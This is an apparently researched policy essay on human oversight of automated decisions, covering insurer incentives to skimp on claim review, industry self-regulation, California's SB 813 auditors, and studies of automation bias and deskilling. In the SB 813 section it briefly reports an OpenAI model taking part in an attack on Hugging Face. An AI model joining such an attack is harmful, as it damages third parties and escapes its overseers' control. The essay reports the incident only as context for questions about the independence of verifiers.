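### How to tell a wish to delegate from eroded judgment

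Suppose that two people ask an assistant every week how to handle a difficult manager, and both follow its advice. One has decided that the assistant is more tactful, while the other has stopped trusting their own view. Their transcripts for any one week could look identical, but several observations over a longer period would separate them:

- Researchers could occasionally insert advice that conflicts with values the person had stated at the start. The considered delegator would keep rejecting it, while the person whose judgment was eroding would reject it less often as the months passed.
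- Each person could list in advance the subjects they want to hand over. Eroding judgment would show up as delegation that spreads well beyond the list, for reasons the person cannot give.
- Without the assistant, the considered delegator would find decisions slower and more tedious but make them about as well as before. The other person would put them off, or decide worse than they did before they started using it.
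- After trying an assistant that hands decisions back, the considered delegator would still choose the one that decides.

Researchers would need to ask people whether they regret delegating and also check some of their beliefs against the facts, because someone who still believes something false would see no reason to regret delegating.

In the closest existing experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Two weeks after the study period, the people who had taken the longer break felt more autonomous and more competent than the others, but the differences were small, at about 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Neither difference was significant at the end of the break.

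This result fits the idea that assistants erode judgment, but people may also have felt proud of managing without one. About 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Some participants had asked friends or colleagues the questions they would normally have put to an assistant, so they may not have started deciding alone.

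The survey also recorded how autonomous people felt, which may differ from how well they decide. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), which Google funded, concludes what its title says, but the perceived gains may not be real. In *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a study of 169 people who had customised a social chatbot, participants reported a greater sense of autonomy, which the researchers warn may be "pseudo-autonomy".

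A better trial would randomly give people either an assistant that decides for them or one that returns decisions to them. After several months, researchers would compare the decisions each group makes without an assistant. Developers already split users between versions before a launch, so they could run this trial by adding a test of unaided decisions at the end.

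## Whether firms can hold to a common standard without the state

An insurer may skimp on review because careful review costs it more than it saves, whatever other insurers do, or because a rival is skimping. In the second case, its executives could want every insurer to review carefully and still stop doing so themselves. An industry standard might help them, if firms kept to it.

### A game between two insurers

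Two hypothetical insurers, A and B, compete to run employers' health plans. Every year, each insurer decides whether its doctors will review flagged claims carefully or skim them. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B reviews carefully | B skims |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews carefully** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **A skims** | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

An insurer that skims while its rival is careful can lower its prices and take the rival's clients. If both skim, neither gains clients, and lawsuits and public anger leave both worse off than if they had been careful.

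If B is careful, A earns 13 by skimming and 10 by being careful. If B skims, A earns 8 by skimming and 6 by being careful. A therefore skims either way. B reasons the same way, so both skim and earn 8, when they could have earned 10 by being careful. Promising each other to be careful doesn't help, because each still earns more by breaking the promise. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

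A penalty for skimming can change the result. Skimming gains an insurer 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival also skims, so an expected penalty above 3 makes careful review the better choice whatever the rival does. With an expected penalty between 2 and 3, each insurer would skim only if the other were careful, so the market would settle with one insurer skimming and the other reviewing carefully.

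The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If an inspector catches skimming one time in ten, the fine has to exceed $30 million for the expected penalty to exceed $3 million. This is true whether a state or a trade association imposes the fine.

### Ways out without a regulator

Employers could deter both insurers from skimming, as a fine would, if they could tell which insurer reviewed carefully and their business brought that insurer more than $3 million a year in extra profit. American insurers now publish some figures that might help buyers choose. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiles the first set, which covers requests for approval before treatment in 2025. The largest insurers denied 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid managed care (private plans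 for people on low incomes) and 18% in the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers reversed 67%, 47% and 43%, respectively, of the denials that patients or doctors appealed.

A shopper can see that Elevance denied 5% of standard Medicare Advantage requests and UnitedHealth 17%. But an insurer can also achieve a low denial rate by requiring prior approval for routine services and nearly always granting it. Insurers don't have to publish how many requests they received, who reviewed them, or how long the reviewers spent. Even the denial rates are public only because a federal rule requires insurers to publish them.

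Repeated dealing can also solve the problem, since the two insurers meet in the same market every year. Suppose each reviews carefully until it catches the other skimming, and then skims forever. An insurer that cheats gains 3 this year and loses 2 in every later year. If a dollar next year is worth *δ* dollars today, the later losses are worth 2*δ* / (1 − *δ*) today. Cheating is unprofitable if that sum is at least 3, which requires *δ* to be at least 0.6. Few firms value next year's dollar at less than 60 cents, so cooperation looks easy.

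It looks much harder once skimming can go unnoticed. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives an exact condition with a computer-checked proof. If *G* is the gain from cheating once, *v* is what cooperation is worth each year, and *ψ* is the chance that the rival notices, cooperation lasts only if

(1 − *δ*) × *G* ≤ *δ* × *ψ* × *v*.

Here *G* is 3 and *v* is 2. If the rival notices one time in ten, *δ* has to be at least about 0.94, and a firm that discounts future profits at 10% a year would cheat. The condition also assumes that nobody raises a false alarm. In practice, a rival's denials might rise because its members had changed, and an insurer that mistook this for skimming would end the cooperation even though the rival had not cheated.

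A shared reputation helps in a different way. Suppose the public blames both insurers whenever either one skims, which costs each 4. Skimming against a careful rival now earns 9, so two careful insurers will stay careful. But if the rival already skims, the public already blames both, and an insurer earns 4 by skimming too and 2 by being careful. The insurers no longer need a fine, but each needs to trust that the other will be careful.

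### The five conditions for a structural tragedy

Dasdan calls a problem a "structural tragedy" when every actor would gain from common restraint, but each does better by abandoning it and something prevents an enforceable agreement. Dasdan's test has five conditions, and human review meets them differently than the race to build stronger AI models does.

| Condition | Human review of decisions | Race to build stronger models |
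|---|---|---|
| Several independent actors | Yes | Yes |
| A choice between restraint and advantage, where taking the advantage harms the others | Partly, because most of the harm falls on patients, applicants and workers | Yes |
| Taking the advantage pays whatever the others do | Often, but not where a mistake costs the firm money | Plausibly, although some developers have accepted costly delays |
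| Every actor gains if all show restraint | Doubtful | Plausibly, since a catastrophe would hurt developers too |
| Barriers to enforcement | Low where one state governs all the firms | High, because developers work in rival countries |

Dasdan proves that the third and fourth conditions are enough to make abandoning restraint the only stable outcome of a single round, even though everyone would prefer mutual restraint. The second condition is part of the setting, and the fifth concerns whether the actors can escape that outcome.

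The fourth condition is the weak point for human review. The invented game assumes that two careful insurers earn more than two that skim. But on the earlier cost calculation, even an insurer with no rivals would have little reason to review a $350 claim carefully. If two skimming insurers earned 11 each, skimming would suit them both and they would face no dilemma. An industry agreement would do nothing for patients, whose losses don't appear in the table. Only a penalty, or clients who cared, would change the insurers' behaviour.

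The condition is more likely to hold when public anger hits a whole industry at once. The killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Brian Thompson, in 2024 set off anger about denied claims that no insurer could have escaped by reviewing claims well. Executives then had a common interest in looking better, but this would not necessarily lead them to review claims better.

The fifth condition gives the state an advantage in human review that it lacks in the race between AI developers. Dasdan considers AI development a harder case than past arms control on most of eight dimensions, partly because no authority governs the competing countries. But an American regulator can order all insurers in its territory to hand over their logs. The difficulty of slowing the AI race therefore does not show that a standard for reviewing insurance claims is unenforceable.

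### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Chemical manufacturers tried to protect their shared reputation through a common standard that carried no penalties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

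Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes called for continuing reductions in waste and emissions but didn't set an amount. Each company chose its own targets, graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when researchers assessed the programme a decade later.

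King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with non-members, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They took the toxic emissions that plants must report to the US government, weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

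Members' slower improvement may not be real. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, a method that relies on only the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not make its members improve faster.

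In defence of Responsible Care, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in those years, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. The federal reporting rule is another possible cause, since it let anyone look up what a plant had released.

King and Lenox also warn that membership can act as a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell good firms from bad ones when all of them display the same commitment. An industry-wide promise that a doctor reviews every denial carries the same risk. It would also be harder to check than Responsible Care was, since insurers file no public record of how carefully their doctors review denials.

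### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects its members' plants. Joseph Rees, who studied it in detail, considers it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

According to King and Lenox, INPO had several advantages over Responsible Care. It had fewer members, and government regulation limited the competition between them, so a careless operator had less to gain. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Operators also had money at stake, because their insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

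The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is good evidence that an industry body can inspect its members seriously, but not that it can manage without the state. Nobody can tell how much of the credit belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the insurer or the lack of competition, and researchers have no non-members to compare with because every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO.

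### Promises from AI companies and health insurers

The best-known voluntary commitments in AI date from 2023, when leading developers promised the White House that they would test their models' security and help people identify AI-generated content, among other things. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on their public conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, was 17%. A company may have scored low because it did not disclose its work rather than because it broke its commitments. None of the commitments required anyone to review a decision about a claim or a job.

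The health insurers' pledge of June 2025 is much closer to the question. The American Medical Association counts roughly 60 insurers that signed it, while Fierce Healthcare counts about 50, including the six largest listed companies. The signatories made six promises about prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs from the insurer before treatment. One was that medical professionals would continue to review every request an insurer refuses on clinical grounds. The insurers' trade group, AHIP (2025), called this "a standard already in place".

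That pledge required nothing new of an insurer already meeting the standard. It set no minimum time for a review and did not require the reviewer to open the patient's file. Cigna's PxDx program fell outside the pledge because it covered claims after treatment, but a doctor who signed refusals of prior authorisation the way doctors signed refusals under PxDx could arguably satisfy the wording.

The first results came in April 2026. Axios' *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges* (2026) reports an industry survey in which insurers said they had dropped 6.5 million prior authorisations, with a fall of more than 15% in Medicare Advantage. KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* reports a cut of 11% across all plans. AHIP did not say which services insurers had dropped from prior authorisation or how much each insurer had cut.

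Patients gain when they no longer need an insurer's approval for a service. But Fierce Healthcare reports that the insurers dropped this requirement for services with clear clinical guidelines and consistent patterns of use. Insurers probably approved most of those requests anyway, so dropping the requirement would save staff time at little risk. Critics told KFF Health News that patients who need the most expensive care still face disproportionate denials.

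Other parts of the pledge have slipped. Eight of the original signers did not join an April 2026 agreement on common electronic requests, though after reporters asked, one of them, EmblemHealth, said it would sign. Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency, had spoken of "public dashboards" to track progress, but a year later none existed. Greg Murphy, a Republican congressman and physician who had attended its launch, said the pledge had "no teeth".

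Nobody has published results for the promise about medical review. The nearest evidence is an American Medical Association (AMA) survey of 1,000 practising physicians, in which 24% said that appropriately qualified clinicians consistently review denials. The AMA ran the survey before the pledge's first major deadline, though the promise on medical review was already in force. The AMA also represents doctors, who dislike prior authorisation, and a physician outside the insurer can seldom see who handled a request. The National Health Law Program, which campaigns for patients, objects in *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* that no standard requires insurers to disclose who makes the decision. It adds that insurers made similar promises in 2018 and 2023, and that prior authorisations then increased.

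In *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms*, Thornton (2026) gives the industry's reasonable reply that its commitments sometimes meet or exceed state and federal standards, especially on response times. In January 2027, insurers will start adopting common documentation standards for 66 services. They also aim to give real-time answers to at least 80% of electronic approval requests that arrive with complete paperwork. These changes would be real improvements, but the deadlines have not passed yet.

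Insurers have good reason to deliver faster answers and fewer forms, which save them money and spare patients trouble. Careful review of refusals often costs insurers money, and it is the hardest of their promises for outsiders to check. The pledge may therefore reduce paperwork without changing what reviewers do.

### Co-regulation through liability insurance

Co-regulation adds an outsider who can inspect a firm and a state that can punish it, both of which Responsible Care and the insurers' pledge lacked. In the two-insurer game, if an auditor catches skimming one time in ten and the fine is $40 million, the expected penalty is $4 million, which is enough to make both insurers careful. Neither the audits nor the fine works without the other. Co-regulation also keeps the speed of soft law, and private auditors can hire specialists to read samples of files.

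Mandatory liability insurance would require a firm to buy cover for the harm its AI systems cause. The insurer would inspect the firm, set conditions and charge more if it were careless, so the firm would be penalized for carelessness before anyone was hurt. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out when this is likely to reduce harm. Insurance also makes firms less careful, since somebody else pays for their mistakes, so it helps only if the insurer's pressure outweighs that effect.

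Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours requiring developers of the most advanced models to carry insurance, but only for catastrophic risks and preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. The mandate would bar a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout acknowledges that insurers elsewhere have underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged box-ticking.

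The case for insurance is much weaker for human review. Trout expects far less benefit for small risks, and wrongful denials usually cause small, separate losses to many people. A liability insurer also cares only about harm that leads to a payout, so if hardly any patients sue over careless denials, it has no reason to charge a careless firm more. An insurance mandate would therefore first need a law that made careless review expensive.

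### Independent verifiers under California's SB 813

California adopted another version when Governor Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must also create procedures for suspending a verifier or ending its designation, for example over a conflict of interest. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

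SB 813 regulates verifiers but does not require any developer or deployer to hire one, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make a firm liable. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. The law's definition of AI is broad enough that an insurer could probably hire a verifier to examine how its doctors review claims, but an insurer whose doctors only skim claims has little reason to do so.

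An earlier version of the bill offered firms a much bigger reward. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that if a certified AI system injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Lawmakers dropped that presumption, and under the enacted law an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle the case. The change gives firms less reason to seek an audit, but it also limits the damage a careless audit can do.

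The main objection to such schemes is that firms choose and pay their own verifiers. SB 813 allows a verifier to charge market rates but bans any payment that depends on the result. It also requires verifiers to be free of the firm's control. These rules stop a firm from paying extra for a pass, but the firm can still hire a more lenient verifier the next year, so a verifier that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

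A verifier can also depend on a firm for the resources it needs to investigate that firm. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, investigated an incident in which an OpenAI model took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as the one in the attack. METR might have struggled to do the work without OpenAI's help, though that doesn't mean it went easy on the company.

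SB 813 does give firms one reason to choose a strict verifier. An audit is only evidence, so a judge can give little weight to an audit from a verifier known for passing everybody. This should matter to a firm that expects to be sued over a serious injury, but it should hardly matter to an insurer that expects few lawsuits over $350 claims.

The state could weaken the commercial tie between verifiers and the firms they audit by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund. That would protect a verifier from losing a client over an unfavorable report. But as long as audits remain voluntary, a careless insurer can avoid a strict verifier by not having an audit.

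## Whether a required human reviewer improves decisions

A law can force deployers to have a person review every decision, which market pressure and industry pledges do not reliably achieve. Review makes the decisions more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce.

### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct outputs. The reviewer corrects 20 errors but introduces about 28, so the total rises from 50 to about 58. Errors increase even though the reviewer leaves 97% of the correct outputs alone, because the system produces 19 times as many correct outputs as wrong ones.

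More generally, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review reduces errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*, which means *c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

When the system errs 5% of the time, the right-hand side is 19, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. This reviewer is only about 13 times as likely. They could pass the test by catching 58% of the errors, or by overriding only 2% of the correct outputs.

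Solving the same condition for *e* gives *e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*), a threshold of about 7% here. This reviewer improves decisions when the system's error rate is above that threshold and makes them worse when it is below. If a new model cuts the system's errors from 50 to 10, the reviewer corrects 4 of them but introduces about 30 new ones, leaving about 36. A review requirement that made sense for poor software can therefore do harm once the software improves, even if the reviewers work as before.

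The reasoning so far assumes that all errors are equally bad. If a doctor reviews only an insurer's refusals, every override favours the patient, and a "spoiled" decision is a payment the insurer did not owe. The reviewer in the example would then be worth having if a wrongful refusal did about one and a half times as much harm as a mistaken payment.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Many systems give a confidence score with each output, so a deployer can send only the doubtful cases to a reviewer. Suppose the 100 cases with the lowest scores contain 30 of the system's 50 errors, and the reviewer's catch and override rates stay the same.

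| Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 28 | 58 |
| The 100 doubtful ones | 12 | 2 | 40 |

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that handing a set of cases to a person raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate on that set than the model. In an example with 1,000 cases, the system gets 70 of the 100 doubtful cases right and the reviewer gets 80. On the other 900, the system gets 880 right and the reviewer about 862. Reviewing only the doubtful cases therefore removes ten errors, while reviewing all 1,000 adds about eight.

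The doubtful cases may be hard for people too, but a reviewer who rarely overrides correct outputs can miss most of the errors and still improve decisions. If 30 of 100 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who wrongly overrides 3% of the correct ones breaks even by catching 7% of the errors.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a system with two cut-offs. The system rejects cases that score below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. The deployer sets the cut-offs so that reviewers receive no more cases than they can handle. However, the framework counts false positives only among the cases that the system accepts by itself, as if reviewers never wrongly accepted anyone.

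Selective review depends on the system being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. In the example, no one reviews the 20 errors the system made with high confidence. A model that has learned to mark down women may do so with high confidence, and reviewers would then see few of those cases. Systems also seem to differ in how well they identify their own doubtful work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

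### What studies found before 2025

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the best-known critique of review requirements. Some policies restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials could override the software, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green found that nearly all of them depended on people being able to oversee an algorithm effectively, although the evidence suggested they could not. People often followed an algorithm's bad advice and overrode its good advice. He also argued that the promise of a human overseer makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems.

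*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results on many tasks from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

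A mandate usually adds a person to a system that could run without one, so the comparison with AI alone matters most. Adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was the better of the two, but when the person was better, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations.

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In classifying bird pictures, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers are least able to spot the AI's mistakes in the tasks where it outperforms them.

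Discrimination is one of the errors that lawmakers most want reviewers to catch. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and a Spanish university tested whether reviewers catch it. To create a pool of job and loan applicants, they had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained "generic" models that used gender and nationality to predict how applicants had performed, and "fair" models that ignored both.

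In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, while others saw grades from a fair or a generic model and were told which kind it was. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

Working alone, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not for Germans. The generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic one could lead to discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, says that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

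Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and those with AI earned no more than those without it. They ignored much of its useful advice, but some of its bias still affected their choices.

The experiment may understate what a good reviewer can do. Participants were given the same few facts about each applicant as the model, and could not interview or phone anyone. In follow-up interviews, they said their value lay in assessing an applicant's particular situation.

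### What newer models have changed

Newer AI models help people perform better, but a person and an AI together still usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also tested AI alone, the combination trailed the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations.

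That gap is wider than the 0.23 found in 2024, but the margins of error overlap and the studies differ, so it doesn't prove that combinations are getting worse. The results vary a lot between experiments. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work. Because they included only peer-reviewed papers, many of the results come from models that developers have since replaced.

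In *Humanwashing*, Wilson and colleagues infer from the 2024 review that better models may lead to worse outcomes. This goes too far, because a human and an AI together can fall further behind the AI alone and still be more accurate than they were with the older model. In the invented example, the better model cut the errors left after review from 58 to 36, even though review added more errors than before. Better models do strengthen the argument that reviewing every decision reduces accuracy.

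Medical trials show a similar pattern. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which GPT-4, released in 2023, diagnosed well on its own but did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning. A later trial found a modest improvement. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that newer models' suggestions helped less experienced doctors, who may be the least able to check them, but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

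AI can also help a person do a review that the law already requires. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, such as one over a debt, a court can rule for the other side by default, but somebody should first check the paperwork. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant made reviewers 5.3 percentage points more accurate at checking legal requirements and cut their time on each requirement by more than 25%. The software helped these reviewers examine documents, whereas a doctor handling flagged claims is checking the software.

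*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the studies may have differed in other ways. But the result is plausible, because giving people the parts they do better keeps them from redoing work the AI does better.

Another approach has the person decide before seeing the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a process in which a person and an AI judge a case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If people are right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the process is right with probability

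*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*q*.

The terms cover the cases where both are right, where only the first person is right, and where only the AI is right. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the people are right 90% of the time, the process is right 98.1% of the time, well above the AI alone. If the people are right 80% of the time, the process falls to 94.4%, slightly below the AI alone.

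In practice, people and AI often get the same hard cases wrong, which reduces the gain. Still, Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups beat both doctors and AI systems because the two made systematically different errors. Such a process also takes more work than ordinary review. If people are right 90% of the time, 1,000 cases would require 1,000 full human judgments and about 140 tie-breaks.

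### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

Automation bias lowers the share of errors a reviewer catches. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience assessed about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced assessed about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

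A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals also found that incorrect AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which reports the study, adds that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. Showing the AI's reasons does not reliably help and can make people trust a wrong answer more, which is a problem for rules that rely on explanations to make review meaningful. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI that explained itself, but both findings can be true because explanations also make good advice more persuasive.

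People can also adopt an AI system's biases. In Wilson, Sim and colleagues' *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people screened applicants for 16 occupations with simulated AI models that favoured certain races. According to HCAMag's *Is your AI hiring system making you racist?*, the researchers found that "participants mirrored the AI". HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, a useful reduction that still left most of the bias in place.

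Automation bias is not inevitable. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who received a chatbot's assessment of a patient with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors still saw each patient themselves, so they had their own evidence. A reviewer who has only the system's output and a few seconds to judge it is much more susceptible to automation bias.

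Reviewers may also become less vigilant over time. Spatola found that assistance built for speed, especially direct answers, led people to rely on it more. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A short trial is therefore a poor guide to what share of errors reviewers will catch after a year, particularly if the system rarely makes them.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. Green similarly told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and tight schedules, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

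More time does not help a reviewer who looks for the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They ran generic checks instead of tests designed to expose a fault, so they felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer needs to be able to do the task, or at least to recognise bad work. Relying on AI might weaken that ability, an effect researchers call deskilling. Green points to an old puzzle known as the "ironies of automation", in which machines take over the routine work that keeps people in practice, but people must still handle the rare, difficult failures.

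*Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish endoscopy centres, drew the most attention. It compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced software that highlights possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

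The Polish study compared two three-month periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients may have differed between the periods, or detection may have fallen for some unrelated reason.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors found polyps more often while using AI, but had no significant lasting gain or loss.

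The experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial probably didn't have a fall as large as the Polish one, but the results don't rule out a smaller one. The trial included few doctors and counted polyps, not adenomas. It also measured the doctors' skill after they had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used AI routinely in the later period and may have paid less attention when it was off. Together, the two studies suggest that deskilling is a plausible risk, but they don't establish that it happens.

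Even a real loss of skill might be worth accepting. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they didn't. That gain of 12.5 percentage points is about twice the Polish loss of 6 points. If both figures applied to one clinic, its patients would benefit overall as long as it used AI in more than about a third of procedures. But the Norwegian trial found no gain for experienced doctors, so the benefit is uncertain too.

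This trade-off is acceptable when a doctor uses AI as a second check, but less so when the law relies on the doctor to catch the AI's mistakes, because a doctor who has lost the ability to find growths unaided will also catch fewer of the growths the AI misses.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person takes blame that could otherwise damage the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

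Green applies this idea to government algorithms, using the example of a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives may well have been careless, but blaming them drew attention away from the decision to use unreliable software.

In the invented example, the reviewer approves 30 of the system's 50 errors without noticing them. The reviewer's name is now on those 30 decisions, although the reviewer neither built nor chose the system. The deployer can say that a trained employee checked every decision, and the developer can say that its product only made recommendations. For this reason, Wagner treats heavy liability for the operator as a warning sign of quasi-automation.

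An employer can also influence what a reviewer regards as an error. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Blaming such a reviewer for a discriminatory decision would not change the policy that led to it. The professionals also asked for guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

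### Green's alternative

Green would make institutions responsible for a system before they use it, instead of treating the individual reviewer as the main safeguard. A public agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need evidence that people could oversee the algorithm effectively. The public could then examine the justification and any such evidence, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the system.

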